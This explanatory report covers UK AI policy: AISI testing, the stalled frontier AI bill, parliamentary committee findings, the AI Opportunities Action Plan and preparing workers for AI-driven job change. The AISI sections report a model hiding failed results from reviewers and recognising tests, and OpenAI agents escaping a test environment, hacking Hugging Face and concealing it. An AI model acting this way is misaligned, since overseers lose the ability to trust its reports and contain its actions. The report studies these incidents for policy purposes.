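# UK AI policy: safety, competitiveness and preparation for changes in work

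## The three aims of UK AI policy and who decides them

The United Kingdom's government tries to shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI) through laws, public money and institutions. Since 2023, its AI policy has had three aims: to make advanced AI safe, to make the country competitive in AI, and to prepare workers for the changes AI makes to their jobs.

The safety aim concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It includes testing those models for dangerous abilities, laws that bind their developers, technical standards and agreements between states. The main British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models and researches their risks.

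Competitiveness is a country's ability to develop, host and use AI in ways that benefit its firms and raise living standards. Policies to improve it include building compute (the chips and data centres needed to train and run models), investing in British AI companies, and raising adoption (the use of AI by firms, public bodies and workers).

Labour preparedness covers the measures a state has ready for AI-driven changes in work. It can overlap with competitiveness. A free course in using a chatbot raises AI adoption, but it prepares workers for change only if it helps them keep a job or find another. A minister's promise to protect workers does little to prepare them until there is a law, a budget or a public body to carry it out.

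### What AI does to a job: the accounts clerk

Arguments about AI and work often confuse four terms. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could in theory perform or assist. Complementarity is how far the nature of a job makes AI likely to assist the worker rather than replace them. Adoption is the actual use of AI. Displacement is the loss of a job, or of the demand for a kind of work, because AI does it instead. *The Capability Ladder* (2026), a paper on modernising curricula, treats displacement as the net fall in demand for labour after accounting for the effect of AI's productivity gains. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) separates exposure, adoption, the reassignment of tasks and changes in employment into distinct stages, and a job can pass through one without reaching the next.

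Consider an invented accounts clerk at a wholesaler, whose job consists of ten tasks.

| What AI can do | The clerk's tasks |
|---|---|
| Perform the task | Enter supplier invoices; match invoices to orders; reconcile the bank statement; code expense claims; send payment reminders; draft the monthly report on debtors |
| Assist the clerk | Answer suppliers' queries; explain unusual spending to managers |
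| Little or nothing | Settle a dispute with an angry customer; take responsibility for stopping a suspect payment |

AI could perform or assist eight of the ten tasks, so the job's exposure is 80%. Its complementarity is probably low. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) judges complementarity from the setting of the work, including responsibility for other people, how critical the decisions are and how serious the consequences of errors are. A judge would score high on all of these, while a clerk's wrong ledger entry is usually easy to correct.

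Suppose the wholesaler has five such clerks, each working 35 hours a week, and buys software for four of the six tasks that AI could perform. If those four tasks take up 40% of the clerks' time, the software frees 70 of their 175 weekly hours, or about two clerks' work, minus any time spent checking its output. The firm might cut two posts. It might wait for two clerks to leave and not replace them, which displaces work without dismissing anyone. Or it might keep all five and use the hours to chase late payers. An exposure of 80% could therefore mean losing two of the five posts or none.

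Estimates of how easily the work of bookkeeping and accounting clerks could be automated vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) cites Frey and Osborne's 98% probability of computerisation and the 35% that Arntz and colleagues reached by analysing tasks. Its own score is 0.41 for the San Francisco Bay Area by 2027, because firms there already use agentic AI at scale but still need people for audit review and unusual cases. That score is meant to reflect likely deployment in one rich region, and none of the three figures is a forecast of how many British clerks will lose their jobs.

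*Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) summarises an International Labour Organization index in which about a quarter of workers worldwide hold jobs with some exposure to generative AI, but only 3.3% are in the highest category. Clerical jobs are among the most exposed. For the UK, the government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) uses IMF estimates that 35% of workers are in jobs with high exposure and high complementarity, meaning that AI is more likely to assist them, and 32% are in jobs with high exposure and low complementarity. The averages for advanced economies are 26% and 32%, so Britain's extra exposure is entirely in jobs that AI is more likely to assist. This is more reassuring than the usual headline that about 70% of British workers are exposed, but only mildly, because researchers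 have not extensively checked such indices against what later happened to jobs. Adoption was also far behind exposure in mid-2025, when only about one in five British firms used AI or planned to.

### The four instruments of labour preparedness

A state can prepare for changes in work by measuring them, training people, setting rights at work, and supporting incomes or jobs. Its readiness depends on what it has in place in each area.

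Measuring means using statistics and research to find out whether wholesalers have bought the software and how clerks' vacancies and pay have changed since. This matters because a fall in hiring has many possible causes. The *Assessment* notes that the occupations most exposed to AI also tend to be sensitive to interest rates, so a government that looked only at vacancies could easily mistake the cause. Training gives clerks skills for the changed job or a different one. They need quite different courses depending on whether they train before the software arrives or after they receive a redundancy notice.

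Rights at work govern how the employer introduces the software. They include duties to inform and consult staff, limits on automated decisions about them, and protection against unfair dismissal. Income or job support covers benefits, help finding work, and subsidised jobs for people who cannot find work on their own.

Each policy instrument leaves gaps. Consultation rights protect a firm's current staff but don't help school-leavers who might have started in jobs the firm never advertised. Retraining is of little use where no one is hiring, and benefits help a household cover its living costs but don't lead to work.

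A ministerial answer from November 2026 gives an early indication of which parts of British AI policy are well developed and which are not. Catherine Fookes, a Labour MP, had asked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) what ministers had discussed about AI and entry-level jobs. In reply, the employment minister, Andrew Western, listed a research institute, free AI training for all adults, apprenticeships, job placements for young people and jobs at data centres (Fookes and Western, 2026, *Employment*). The list covers measurement and training well and job support in part, but includes nothing on rights at work, which another department handles, or on income for people who lose their jobs. Western also wrote that there was "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today".

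### How the aims help and hinder one another

The 70 hours that the wholesaler frees raise productivity but could also displace workers, and the same is true of AI across the economy. The *Assessment* cites OECD estimates that AI will add 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade, the largest gain in the G7 after the United States. In March 2026 the then chancellor, Rachel Reeves, set a goal for the UK to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, according to techUK's *Chancellor's AI Adoption Summit and Government's AI Adoption Package*. Faster adoption brings the gains forward but leaves colleges, jobcentres and workers less time to adjust. Slow adoption also harms workers, because firms that fall behind their rivals cut jobs.

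The severity of this conflict depends partly on what kind of AI firms adopt. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* reviews work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who argue that innovation can automate existing tasks or create tasks in which people remain important. If they are right, a government can do more than speed up or slow down adoption. It also matters who keeps the gain. The UK is a net importer of AI services and infrastructure, according to the prospectus *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), so some of what British firms save on clerks will go to foreign suppliers.

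The dispute between safety and competitiveness is over whether rules build trust or slow firms down. British governments have argued for years that they build trust. Theresa May's 2017 Industrial Strategy promised that safe and ethical use of AI would give "confidence and clarity to citizens and business". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, nonetheless describes growth and the reduction of risk as competing objectives. The Next Web reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* that ministers were still weighing how far they could regulate without deterring investment when Burnham's government took over. The effect on firms depends heavily on whom a rule binds. A testing duty on a handful of frontier developers costs a wholesaler that uses AI almost nothing directly, whereas a duty on every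 business that uses AI would apply to the wholesaler too.

Job losses could also undermine the other aims. If clerks lose their jobs and get no help, voters and unions have reason to resist AI in hospitals and councils too. This argument is plausible rather than established, but ministers take the worry seriously. On his promotion in July 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that the public was right to share concerns "for jobs, for the pace of change", as quoted in ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*. Safety work can more directly help the country prepare for changes in work. AISI tests how long and complex a task AI can complete unaided, which gives economists early notice of which work may change next.

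### Governments and their priorities since 2021

Boris Johnson's government published a National AI Strategy in 2021, a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". According to Ritchie and colleagues, it kept to the view that existing regulators should govern the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. A July 2022 policy paper asked those regulators to prefer guidance and voluntary measures. Rishi Sunak's government kept this approach in its March 2023 white paper on regulation, which gave existing regulators a set of common principles and proposed no new AI regulator. But ChatGPT had appeared a few months earlier, and concern about frontier models was growing. In 2023 Sunak also created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), founded the institute that is now AISI, and hosted the first international AI Safety Summit.

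Labour won the election of July 2024 under Keir Starmer, having promised a law to regulate the most powerful AI models. Two years later, there was still no such law. The government acted sooner on competitiveness, publishing its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025.

Labour preparedness came last. The 2021 strategy had mentioned disruption to jobs, but most of the institutions for dealing with it date from 2025 and 2026. In September 2025 Starmer (2025) told Parliament that he was moving apprenticeships, adult further education and the agency Skills England from the Department for Education (DfE) to DWP. In January 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, launched an AI and Future of Work Unit inside DSIT. She wanted it to produce evidence and coordinate the work of DWP, DfE, the business department and the Treasury, according to Civil Service World's *New cross-government AI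 and Future of Work Unit launched*. The AI Economics Institute (AIEI), which studies AI's effects on productivity, jobs and growth, followed in June.

*Building government capacity for the future of work* (2026), by the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), traces these arrangements to the Pissarides Review, a three-year research programme that IFOW hosted. The review's final report, published in January 2025, called for a dedicated unit at the centre of government and a corresponding minister. IFOW has an interest in this account because it hosted the review and also advised on the unit, but the sequence of events is consistent with it.

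### Who holds each aim now

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 after Starmer resigned, and abolished DSIT within days. The official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, shows that its work went to three departments. The Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the other departments, took on AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and AISI. The Department for Business and Trade took on science and innovation and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). The culture department became the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) and took on telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service, which builds the state's digital services. ITPro instead described a merger with the business department, while Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to 'rewire government'*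 reported that most functions were going to the culture department.

Narayan works in both the Cabinet Office and BIST, and attends Cabinet. His official profile, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, lists his responsibilities as AISI and the AIEI at the Cabinet Office, and "AI policy", compute and adoption across the economy at BIST. Three other ministers are responsible for the other measures to prepare for changes in work, and their briefs appear in *The Rt Hon Baroness Smith of Malvern*, *Kate Dearden MP* and *Minister of State (Minister for Employment)*.

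| Aim or instrument | Minister | Department |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of frontier AI | Kanishka Narayan | Cabinet Office |
| Competitiveness: compute, investment, adoption by firms | Kanishka Narayan, under Jonathan Reynolds | BIST |
| Competitiveness: adoption in the public sector | Kanishka Narayan | Cabinet Office |
| Preparedness: measuring | Kanishka Narayan, with the Treasury under John Healey | Cabinet Office and Treasury |
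| Preparedness: training | Baroness Smith of Malvern | DWP and DfE |
| Preparedness: rights at work | Kate Dearden | BIST |
| Preparedness: income or job support | Andrew Western | DWP |

One minister is therefore responsible for both safety and competitiveness, while no single minister is responsible for preparing for changes in work. Dearden's brief includes "AI and the workforce" and Western's includes AI's impact on the labour market, so the two appear to overlap. The arrangement has one practical merit, which is that a clerk who loses her job at 45 can go to a single department, DWP under Pat McFadden, for benefits, job search and an apprenticeship.

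The Institute for Government, a think tank, has praised one half of Burnham's reorganisation and criticised the other. Markson (2026), in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*, reported that its chief executive, Hannah White, called the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (OPMC) "long overdue". The OPMC brings together No. 10 and the core of the Cabinet Office. White's colleague Heloise Dunlop thought abolishing DSIT was a mistake. She pointed out in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that the AI minister now answers to two departments, neither of which runs the Government Digital Service, although he is responsible for public-sector adoption. Before the change, a Labour source had told the Financial Times of a sense that DSIT was not "firing on all cylinders", according to Electronic Specifier's *Andy Burnham scraps DSIT in department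 shakeup*. Dunlop replied that a struggling department needed backing, and that reorganisation takes up time and reduces focus. Her objection about digital services is hard to answer in principle, but five months is too short to judge the results.

Burnham has set up two bodies to coordinate AI policy. One is the AI Taskforce, announced in July 2026, which sits in the OPMC and directs the government's AI strategy. Narayan leads it, and its chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the Prime Minister. Vallance is a former chief scientific adviser who had just left his post as science minister. The taskforce is modelled on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce, a small unit with a clear line to No. 10, although the vaccine programme had one measurable goal and AI strategy has at least three. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the AI Taskforce's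 remit is to transform public services and unlock growth and prosperity. This covers competitiveness but not frontier risk or job displacement, although AISI moved into the same office.

The second body is an AI Cabinet Committee, which Burnham announced on 30 November 2026 and will chair himself. Cabinet committees are groups of ministers whose decisions can bind the whole government, so this one could settle disputes between departments that a taskforce could not. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives its purpose as unlocking AI's opportunities "while managing it safely", which covers two of the three aims. The announcement named no members besides the Prime Minister, so it is unclear whether McFadden will have a seat. His department would deal with most of the people AI puts out of work.

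## The AI Security Institute and the missing law on frontier AI

British policy on frontier AI relies mainly on AISI, which has no legal power over the companies whose models it tests. Labour promised a bill to bind those companies, but it had not reached Parliament by early December 2026.

### From Bletchley to the AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak announced the institute in October 2023, a few days before he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Separately, and more importantly for the new institute, several leading developers agreed that governments should help test their next models before release, but this agreement was not legally enforceable.

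*AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes the institute as the world's first state-sponsored organisation devoted to advanced AI safety in the public interest. The institute tests models before and after their release.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks that affect security, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute still studies wider questions, including whether people could lose control of AI systems, which was the subject of its letter to the Prime Minister in November 2026. The new name was nonetheless easy to read as a gesture to the Trump administration, because days before the change Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration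 of the Paris AI summit.

In a typical test, a developer gives AISI's staff access to a model. The staff set it tasks that require skills people could use to cause harm, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and measure how often it succeeds. They also try to get round the safeguards that should make it refuse harmful requests. AISI then passes its findings to the developer, who decides how to respond.

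*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). In 85% of runs, it suspected it was being tested. This makes test results harder to rely on, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere, and legal powers would not solve that problem.

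### Testing by consent

Suppose that three weeks before a model's planned release, AISI finds that the model can help an amateur write damaging malware, but the developer's staff disagree. AISI can argue its case with the company and warn ministers, but it cannot delay the release. It also could not have demanded access if the developer had never offered the model for testing.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) similarly warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company assessments differ.

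There are still reasons to keep the arrangement. Companies may show more to a technical partner than to a regulator that could punish them for what it finds. A legal right of access would also be hard to enforce against a firm that builds its models in California. AISI has not asked for such powers. Its staff wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that they were "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". They wanted to help the industry develop good practice, which could later inform formal technical standards. They also conceded that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model.

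An incident in July 2026 showed what they meant. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their test environment, hacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal it. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about it on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient. She also objected to Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while he remained chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. Her complaint is fair, because independence from AI companies is particularly important in a system that depends on good relations with a few of them.

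### Why there is still no bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July made a similar commitment. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had meant to publish a bill before Christmas but had held it back, partly to align with Donald Trump's new administration and partly because they feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year. Kyle now wanted a broader bill that would also deal with AI and copyright.

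By January 2026, some critics were worried about business rather than safety. In a Lords debate published by Parallel Parliament (2026), one speaker said the government had "stalled" on rules due in that parliamentary session. The speaker said companies had to prepare for potentially heavy-handed measures without knowing what they would be, which was no way to encourage growth. The session ended without a bill.

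Narayan gave a different account of government policy in May 2026, when he was still a junior minister. He told MPs that ministers were building expertise through AISI, developing an industry of firms that check AI systems, and "ensuring robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. Under this approach, the health regulator deals with AI in hospitals and the financial regulator with AI in banks, which leaves nobody with authority over a model during training.

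At Labour's conference in the autumn he went further and claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would surpass human abilities and perhaps escape human control. According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, he argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system and that its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

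The legal half of this argument is weak. Breese cites John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the position in English law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, which is different from a ban. Another lawyer, Gregor Schmid, pointed to Getty Images' case against Stability AI, in which Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The infrastructure half is more realistic, but it concerns only what people could build in Britain. Neither half deals with models that companies train abroad and sell to British customers.

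On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*. This is close to the worry the Guardian had reported almost two years earlier. In between, ministers gave other reasons, citing copyright, existing regulators and a lack of infrastructure, but the fear of losing American companies or their products seems the most persistent obstacle to a law.

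As Rough notes, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly to deal with illegal AI-generated content. They had not used the power by mid-October. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, still before Parliament, would require organisations to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. The Prime Minister's Office says the bill covers essential services such as health, energy and water, along with data centres and managed IT providers. The bill would help the government learn quickly of an attack on a hospital, but it is not designed to reveal that a developer's agents had escaped a test.

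### The ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth*

The most detailed case for a frontier law has come from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, the MPs who scrutinise Reynolds's department. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it took evidence on 13 October 2026 from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then from current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally from AISI and senior officials. It published its report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November. Seven of the committee's eleven members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, are Labour MPs, so ministers cannot easily dismiss the report as the work of their opponents.

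The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework. They fall at different stages in the life of a model.

| Stage | What the committee found missing or too weak |
|---|---|
| Deciding what is acceptable | Definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds |
| Training and use inside the company | Controls on training, internal deployment and containment; protection for whistleblowers |
| Before release | Legal powers of access to models; independent verification of safety claims; evidence of safety; safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
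| After release or an accident | Compulsory incident reporting; powers to restrict or halt deployment; liability and redress |

The first gap affects most of the others. A power to stop an unsafe model is hard to use fairly if neither Parliament nor the government has said how much risk is too much. AISI can measure how often a model succeeds at a dangerous task, but the committee argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks are acceptable for society.

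In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal evaluation, so a law that applied only at the point of release would not have covered it. Rules on containment might have made the escape less likely, and with compulsory reporting the government would have learned of it promptly. Whistleblower protection would matter most if a company tried to hide such an event.

Irreversible release is a problem with open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. Anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. The committee was particularly concerned about Chinese developers, whose cheap open-weight models could spread widely through the British economy. A British law is least able to close this gap, because a British court could fine a British company for using such a model but could do little to stop a Chinese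 laboratory from publishing one.

To deal with the gaps, the committee proposed combining five approaches, because it thought each had limits on its own:

- Targeted laws would address known risks, though Parliament would have to keep updating them.
- A statutory duty on developers to prevent harm would reach risks that nobody had listed in advance, at the price of some uncertainty about what the duty required.
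- A framework of digital rights would give people protections and a remedy when AI harmed them.
- New criminal offences would cover people who misuse models to do harm. They would not help much when a model acts against everyone's instructions.
- International cooperation, including a convention on AI safety, could reach foreign developers if their governments agreed to it.

A bill containing this whole programme would take years to draft and pass. The MPs wanted ministers to begin with a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together. That advice is risky because a government that has delayed for two years could easily spend another year writing the strategy.

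### Does safety speed up adoption?

The committee argues that Britain gains economically from AI only if firms and public bodies use it, that they will not use it widely unless they trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. On this reasoning, rules for developers should increase growth. Using the OECD's estimates of AI's effect on productivity, the MPs calculate that AI could add up to £38 billion to output each year and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

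Those sums use the top of the OECD's range. The bottom gives about £12 billion a year by the same method. More importantly, they are estimates of what AI might add to the economy, not of how much guardrails might increase the use of AI. If better rules brought forward a tenth of the gain, the rules would be worth a tenth of these figures.

Adoption was also already low in mid-2025, a year before the incidents that worried the committee, so something else was holding most firms back then, perhaps a lack of skills or need. The wholesaler with five accounts clerks is unlikely to buy invoice software just because OpenAI must report its accidents to a regulator. It cares whether the software matches invoices correctly, and who pays if the software approves a fraudulent one. The gap on liability and redress is therefore more directly connected to adoption than most of the other nine.

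Some parliamentarians have taken nearly the opposite view. In early 2024 a Lords committee chaired by Baroness Stowell warned that concern about catastrophe was holding back Britain's ambitions for AI, as reported in IT Pro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*. The committee objected to the choice of risks to focus on, but still wanted effective regulatory oversight and protection for copyright holders, together with more computing power and support for start-ups. It reported before AI agents had attacked other organisations' systems, so its judgement of the danger may be out of date.

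The committee's argument that safety speeds adoption is stronger for agents than for the chatbots and invoice software that most firms started with. An agent needs access to accounts, customer records or payment systems, and an employer who has read about agents breaking out of tests has good reason to hesitate. A serious accident in the NHS could set back public-sector adoption for years. Safety may also bring in money directly, since the committee thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, the business of checking other people's systems. The argument seems plausible for the next stage of AI use but poorly supported as an explanation of slow adoption so far, and the case for preventing severe harm does not depend on it.

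### The letter of 29 November and the four principles

Eleven days after the committee published its report, AISI's director and its research director wrote to the Prime Minister. Burnham asked them to make the letter public, and it appeared the next day. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement.

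The directors gave evidence that the process had begun. According to Faisal, OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares, and Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that fully recursive improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They knew of no method that ensures a model consistently does what its developers intend.

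Their central judgement was more cautious than some of the headlines. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. But they added, as Self (2026) reports in *Burnham*, that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might come only once it was under way. If that is right, a government that waits for certainty will probably act too late.

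On 30 November, Burnham took up the warning at the Commons Liaison Committee, which is made up of select committee chairs, and called for international agreement on four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good, for example in science and medicine, and be kept from people who would misuse it.

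Burnham wants the G20 group of major economies to adopt these ideas as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, and he has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. New money from the October Budget should help AISI do this extra work. But the leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long to act, The Straits Times reported.

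The principles look similar to the proposals in *Guardrails for growth*. The first would need a power to intervene, the second would need incident reporting, and the third would need access to models and independent verification. Burnham is asking other countries to agree to safeguards that British law does not yet contain.

### International agreement first, or a British law now

Ministers have a serious case for seeking international standards before passing a domestic law. Most of the best models are built by companies based in the United States and China, which the committee acknowledges are outside Britain's jurisdiction. If Britain acts alone, it may lose access to their products, as Reynolds fears, or drive away their British offices. Common standards would also spare developers from having to pass different tests for each regulator. AISI's technical reputation gives Britain unusual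 influence over those standards, and a quarrel with Washington over a domestic law could reduce that influence.

The Manchester Compact may turn out to be another voluntary promise, because G20 agreements do not normally have legal force. The committee is taking evidence on a stronger option, a global convention on AI safety. But treaties are slow, and the United States and China would both have to accept limits on companies they regard as national assets. Meanwhile, Britain would have no legal power to require a test.

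Reynolds's objection applies to some proposals more than others. A company might well withhold a model from Britain if a British regulator could halt its release, and the EU's experience with binding rules is the natural place to look for evidence. OpenAI seems less likely to give up British customers because it had to report a serious accident. Britain can also protect whistleblowers in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters and OpenAI and Anthropic employ people, without Washington's permission. A short bill covering incident reporting, whistleblowers and AISI's right to test models sold in Britain would leave the most contentious powers for later negotiation and give Burnham an example to show the G20.

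The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, wants a domestic law for different reasons. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026 after an inquiry of more than a year, concentrates on harm that AI is already doing. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, the profiling of prisoners, and software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause. The people affected often do not know that AI was involved, and those who do may be unable to find out how it reached its result. Many regulators deal with part of the problem, but none coordinates the overall response.

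The committee objected especially that developers can use contracts to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. A council or small firm usually knows far less than the developer about how a model works. The committee therefore asked for an AI Bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses and strong penalties. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) stresses that the rules would cover the entire supply chain. According to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026), the 20 recommendations include duties of due diligence on developers and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions. Ministers had until mid-November to reply.

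Both committees want legislation, but they want different laws. A frontier law would apply to perhaps a dozen companies, most of them foreign. The human rights committee's bill would apply to AI across the economy, including a wholesaler that uses it to monitor its clerks, and would cost ordinary businesses more. It would also be easier to enforce, since those businesses are in Britain. Combining the two, as Kyle's planned comprehensive bill might have done, would let the harder arguments about copyright and everyday uses delay the narrower rules on frontier models.

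### The workforce inquiry that came first

The business committee spent the autumn on safety, which it had not originally planned to do. In February 2026, when it was still the Business and Trade Committee, it put "AI, productivity and the future workforce" first among its seven priorities for the year, according to techUK's *Priorities for growth* (2026). It heard its first witnesses on that subject on 14 April. The transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) shows that Byrne called the panel on 8 July the final one. The committee does not appear to have published a report on that inquiry by early December, almost five months later, whereas it published its safety report five weeks after the first safety hearing.

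This is not good evidence that the MPs care more about safety than jobs. AI agents had attacked real organisations over the summer, former employees of the AI companies were ready to testify, and the G20 presidency gave the committee a deadline. Burnham's reorganisation had also changed the departments responsible for AI less than a fortnight after the last workforce hearing, so any recommendations might have had to go to different departments. Evidence about jobs accumulates more slowly than evidence about a hacked company, so a careful report may take longer. The committee has described *Guardrails for growth* as the first in a series on AI adoption, safety and governance.

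The content of the workforce hearings is better evidence of priorities than the order of the reports. The first session opened with the global race to build frontier AI and the computing power, data, talent and investment it requires. The third panel that day began with the shortage of capital for growing British companies, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). None of the three ministers at the final hearing, Kate Dearden, Blair McDougall and Narayan, came from DWP, although a committee that scrutinises the business department would naturally call that department's ministers first. *Guardrails for growth* cites the April evidence by name to support the point that Britain could make money by exporting AI assurance.

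Whatever the reason for the delay, ministers must now respond to detailed recommendations on ten gaps in AI safety, but have yet to receive any from the committee's inquiry into the workforce.

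## The AI Opportunities Action Plan and the drive for competitiveness

Labour moved much faster on growth than on its promised frontier AI law, which stalled. Soon after the 2024 election, Peter Kyle commissioned a plan from Matt Clifford, the adviser whose later job at Anthropic drew a complaint from Dame Chi Onwurah. The resulting document, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), contains 50 recommendations and the slogan that Britain should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker".

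Clifford argued that investing too little was a much bigger risk than investing too much. If AI progress slowed, Britain would still gain from better infrastructure and from using existing AI tools. If progress continued, a country with its own AI industry would help decide how people used the technology, and other countries would have to accept those decisions. This argument is stronger for skills and research than for hardware. Clifford estimated that a pound spent on AI chips in 2030 would buy eight times as much computing power as a pound spent when he wrote, so chips bought early lose value quickly.

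### Fifty recommendations, one on lost jobs

The recommendations fall into eight groups.

| Theme | Recommendations | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing infrastructure | 1–6 | 6 | Expand public compute twentyfold by 2030 |
| Data | 7–13 | 7 | Open at least five valuable public datasets to AI researchers |
| Talent and skills | 14–22 | 9 | Create a scholarship on the scale of the Rhodes |
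| Regulation, safety and assurance | 23–30 | 8 | Continue to support and expand AISI |
| Adoption in government | 31–42 | 12 | Pay for successful pilots to spread nationally |
| Public and private sectors together | 43–46 | 4 | Use state purchasing to support new suppliers |
| Adoption by firms | 47–49 | 3 | Appoint an AI champion for each key industry |
| British AI companies | 50 | 1 | Set up a unit to invest in them |

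Recommendation 19 is the only one about workers whose jobs AI might replace. In it, the plan accepts that AI will replace some jobs and recommends that the government provide enough opportunities to retrain, both for work with AI and more widely. The other eight recommendations on talent concern the supply of AI specialists, through university courses, fellowships, visas and headhunting. Recommendation 19 has no budget, target or deadline, whereas the recommendation on public compute specifies how many times capacity should grow and by when.

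Kyle had asked Clifford for a plan about opportunities, so it would be unfair to expect a full labour market policy. But the government published it with no companion plan for workers, and did not set up its AI and Future of Work Unit until a year later.

Safety is also a modest part of the plan. Only two of the eight recommendations on regulation, those on AISI and on assurance, are mainly about checking AI systems. Several of the others are about getting regulators to help firms innovate. Clifford did say it was essential to clarify quickly how Britain would regulate frontier models, but ministers have still not done so.

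The plan's estimate of the economic gains from AI needs some caution. It says AI adoption could add £400 billion to the British economy by 2030, a figure it takes from a report by the consultancy Public First on Google's impact in the UK. MPs on the business committee later reached the same figure using the top of the OECD's range, but over ten years.

### Pledges and results after one year

A year later, DSIT's progress review, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), reported that the government had met 38 of the 50 commitments. This figure counts actions taken rather than results. For example, the government had designated five AI Growth Zones, but the review lists taking them "from designation to delivery" among the work still to do.

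Most of the money in the review is also for future spending. The review describes funds as "committed", "earmarked" or "up to" a certain amount, and gives no total for what departments had spent.

| Programme | Money pledged or planned | What existed by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public compute | £2 billion of public money by 2030 | The Isambard-AI supercomputer, running in Bristol since July 2025 |
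| National supercomputer in Edinburgh | £750 million of public money | Funding commitment only |
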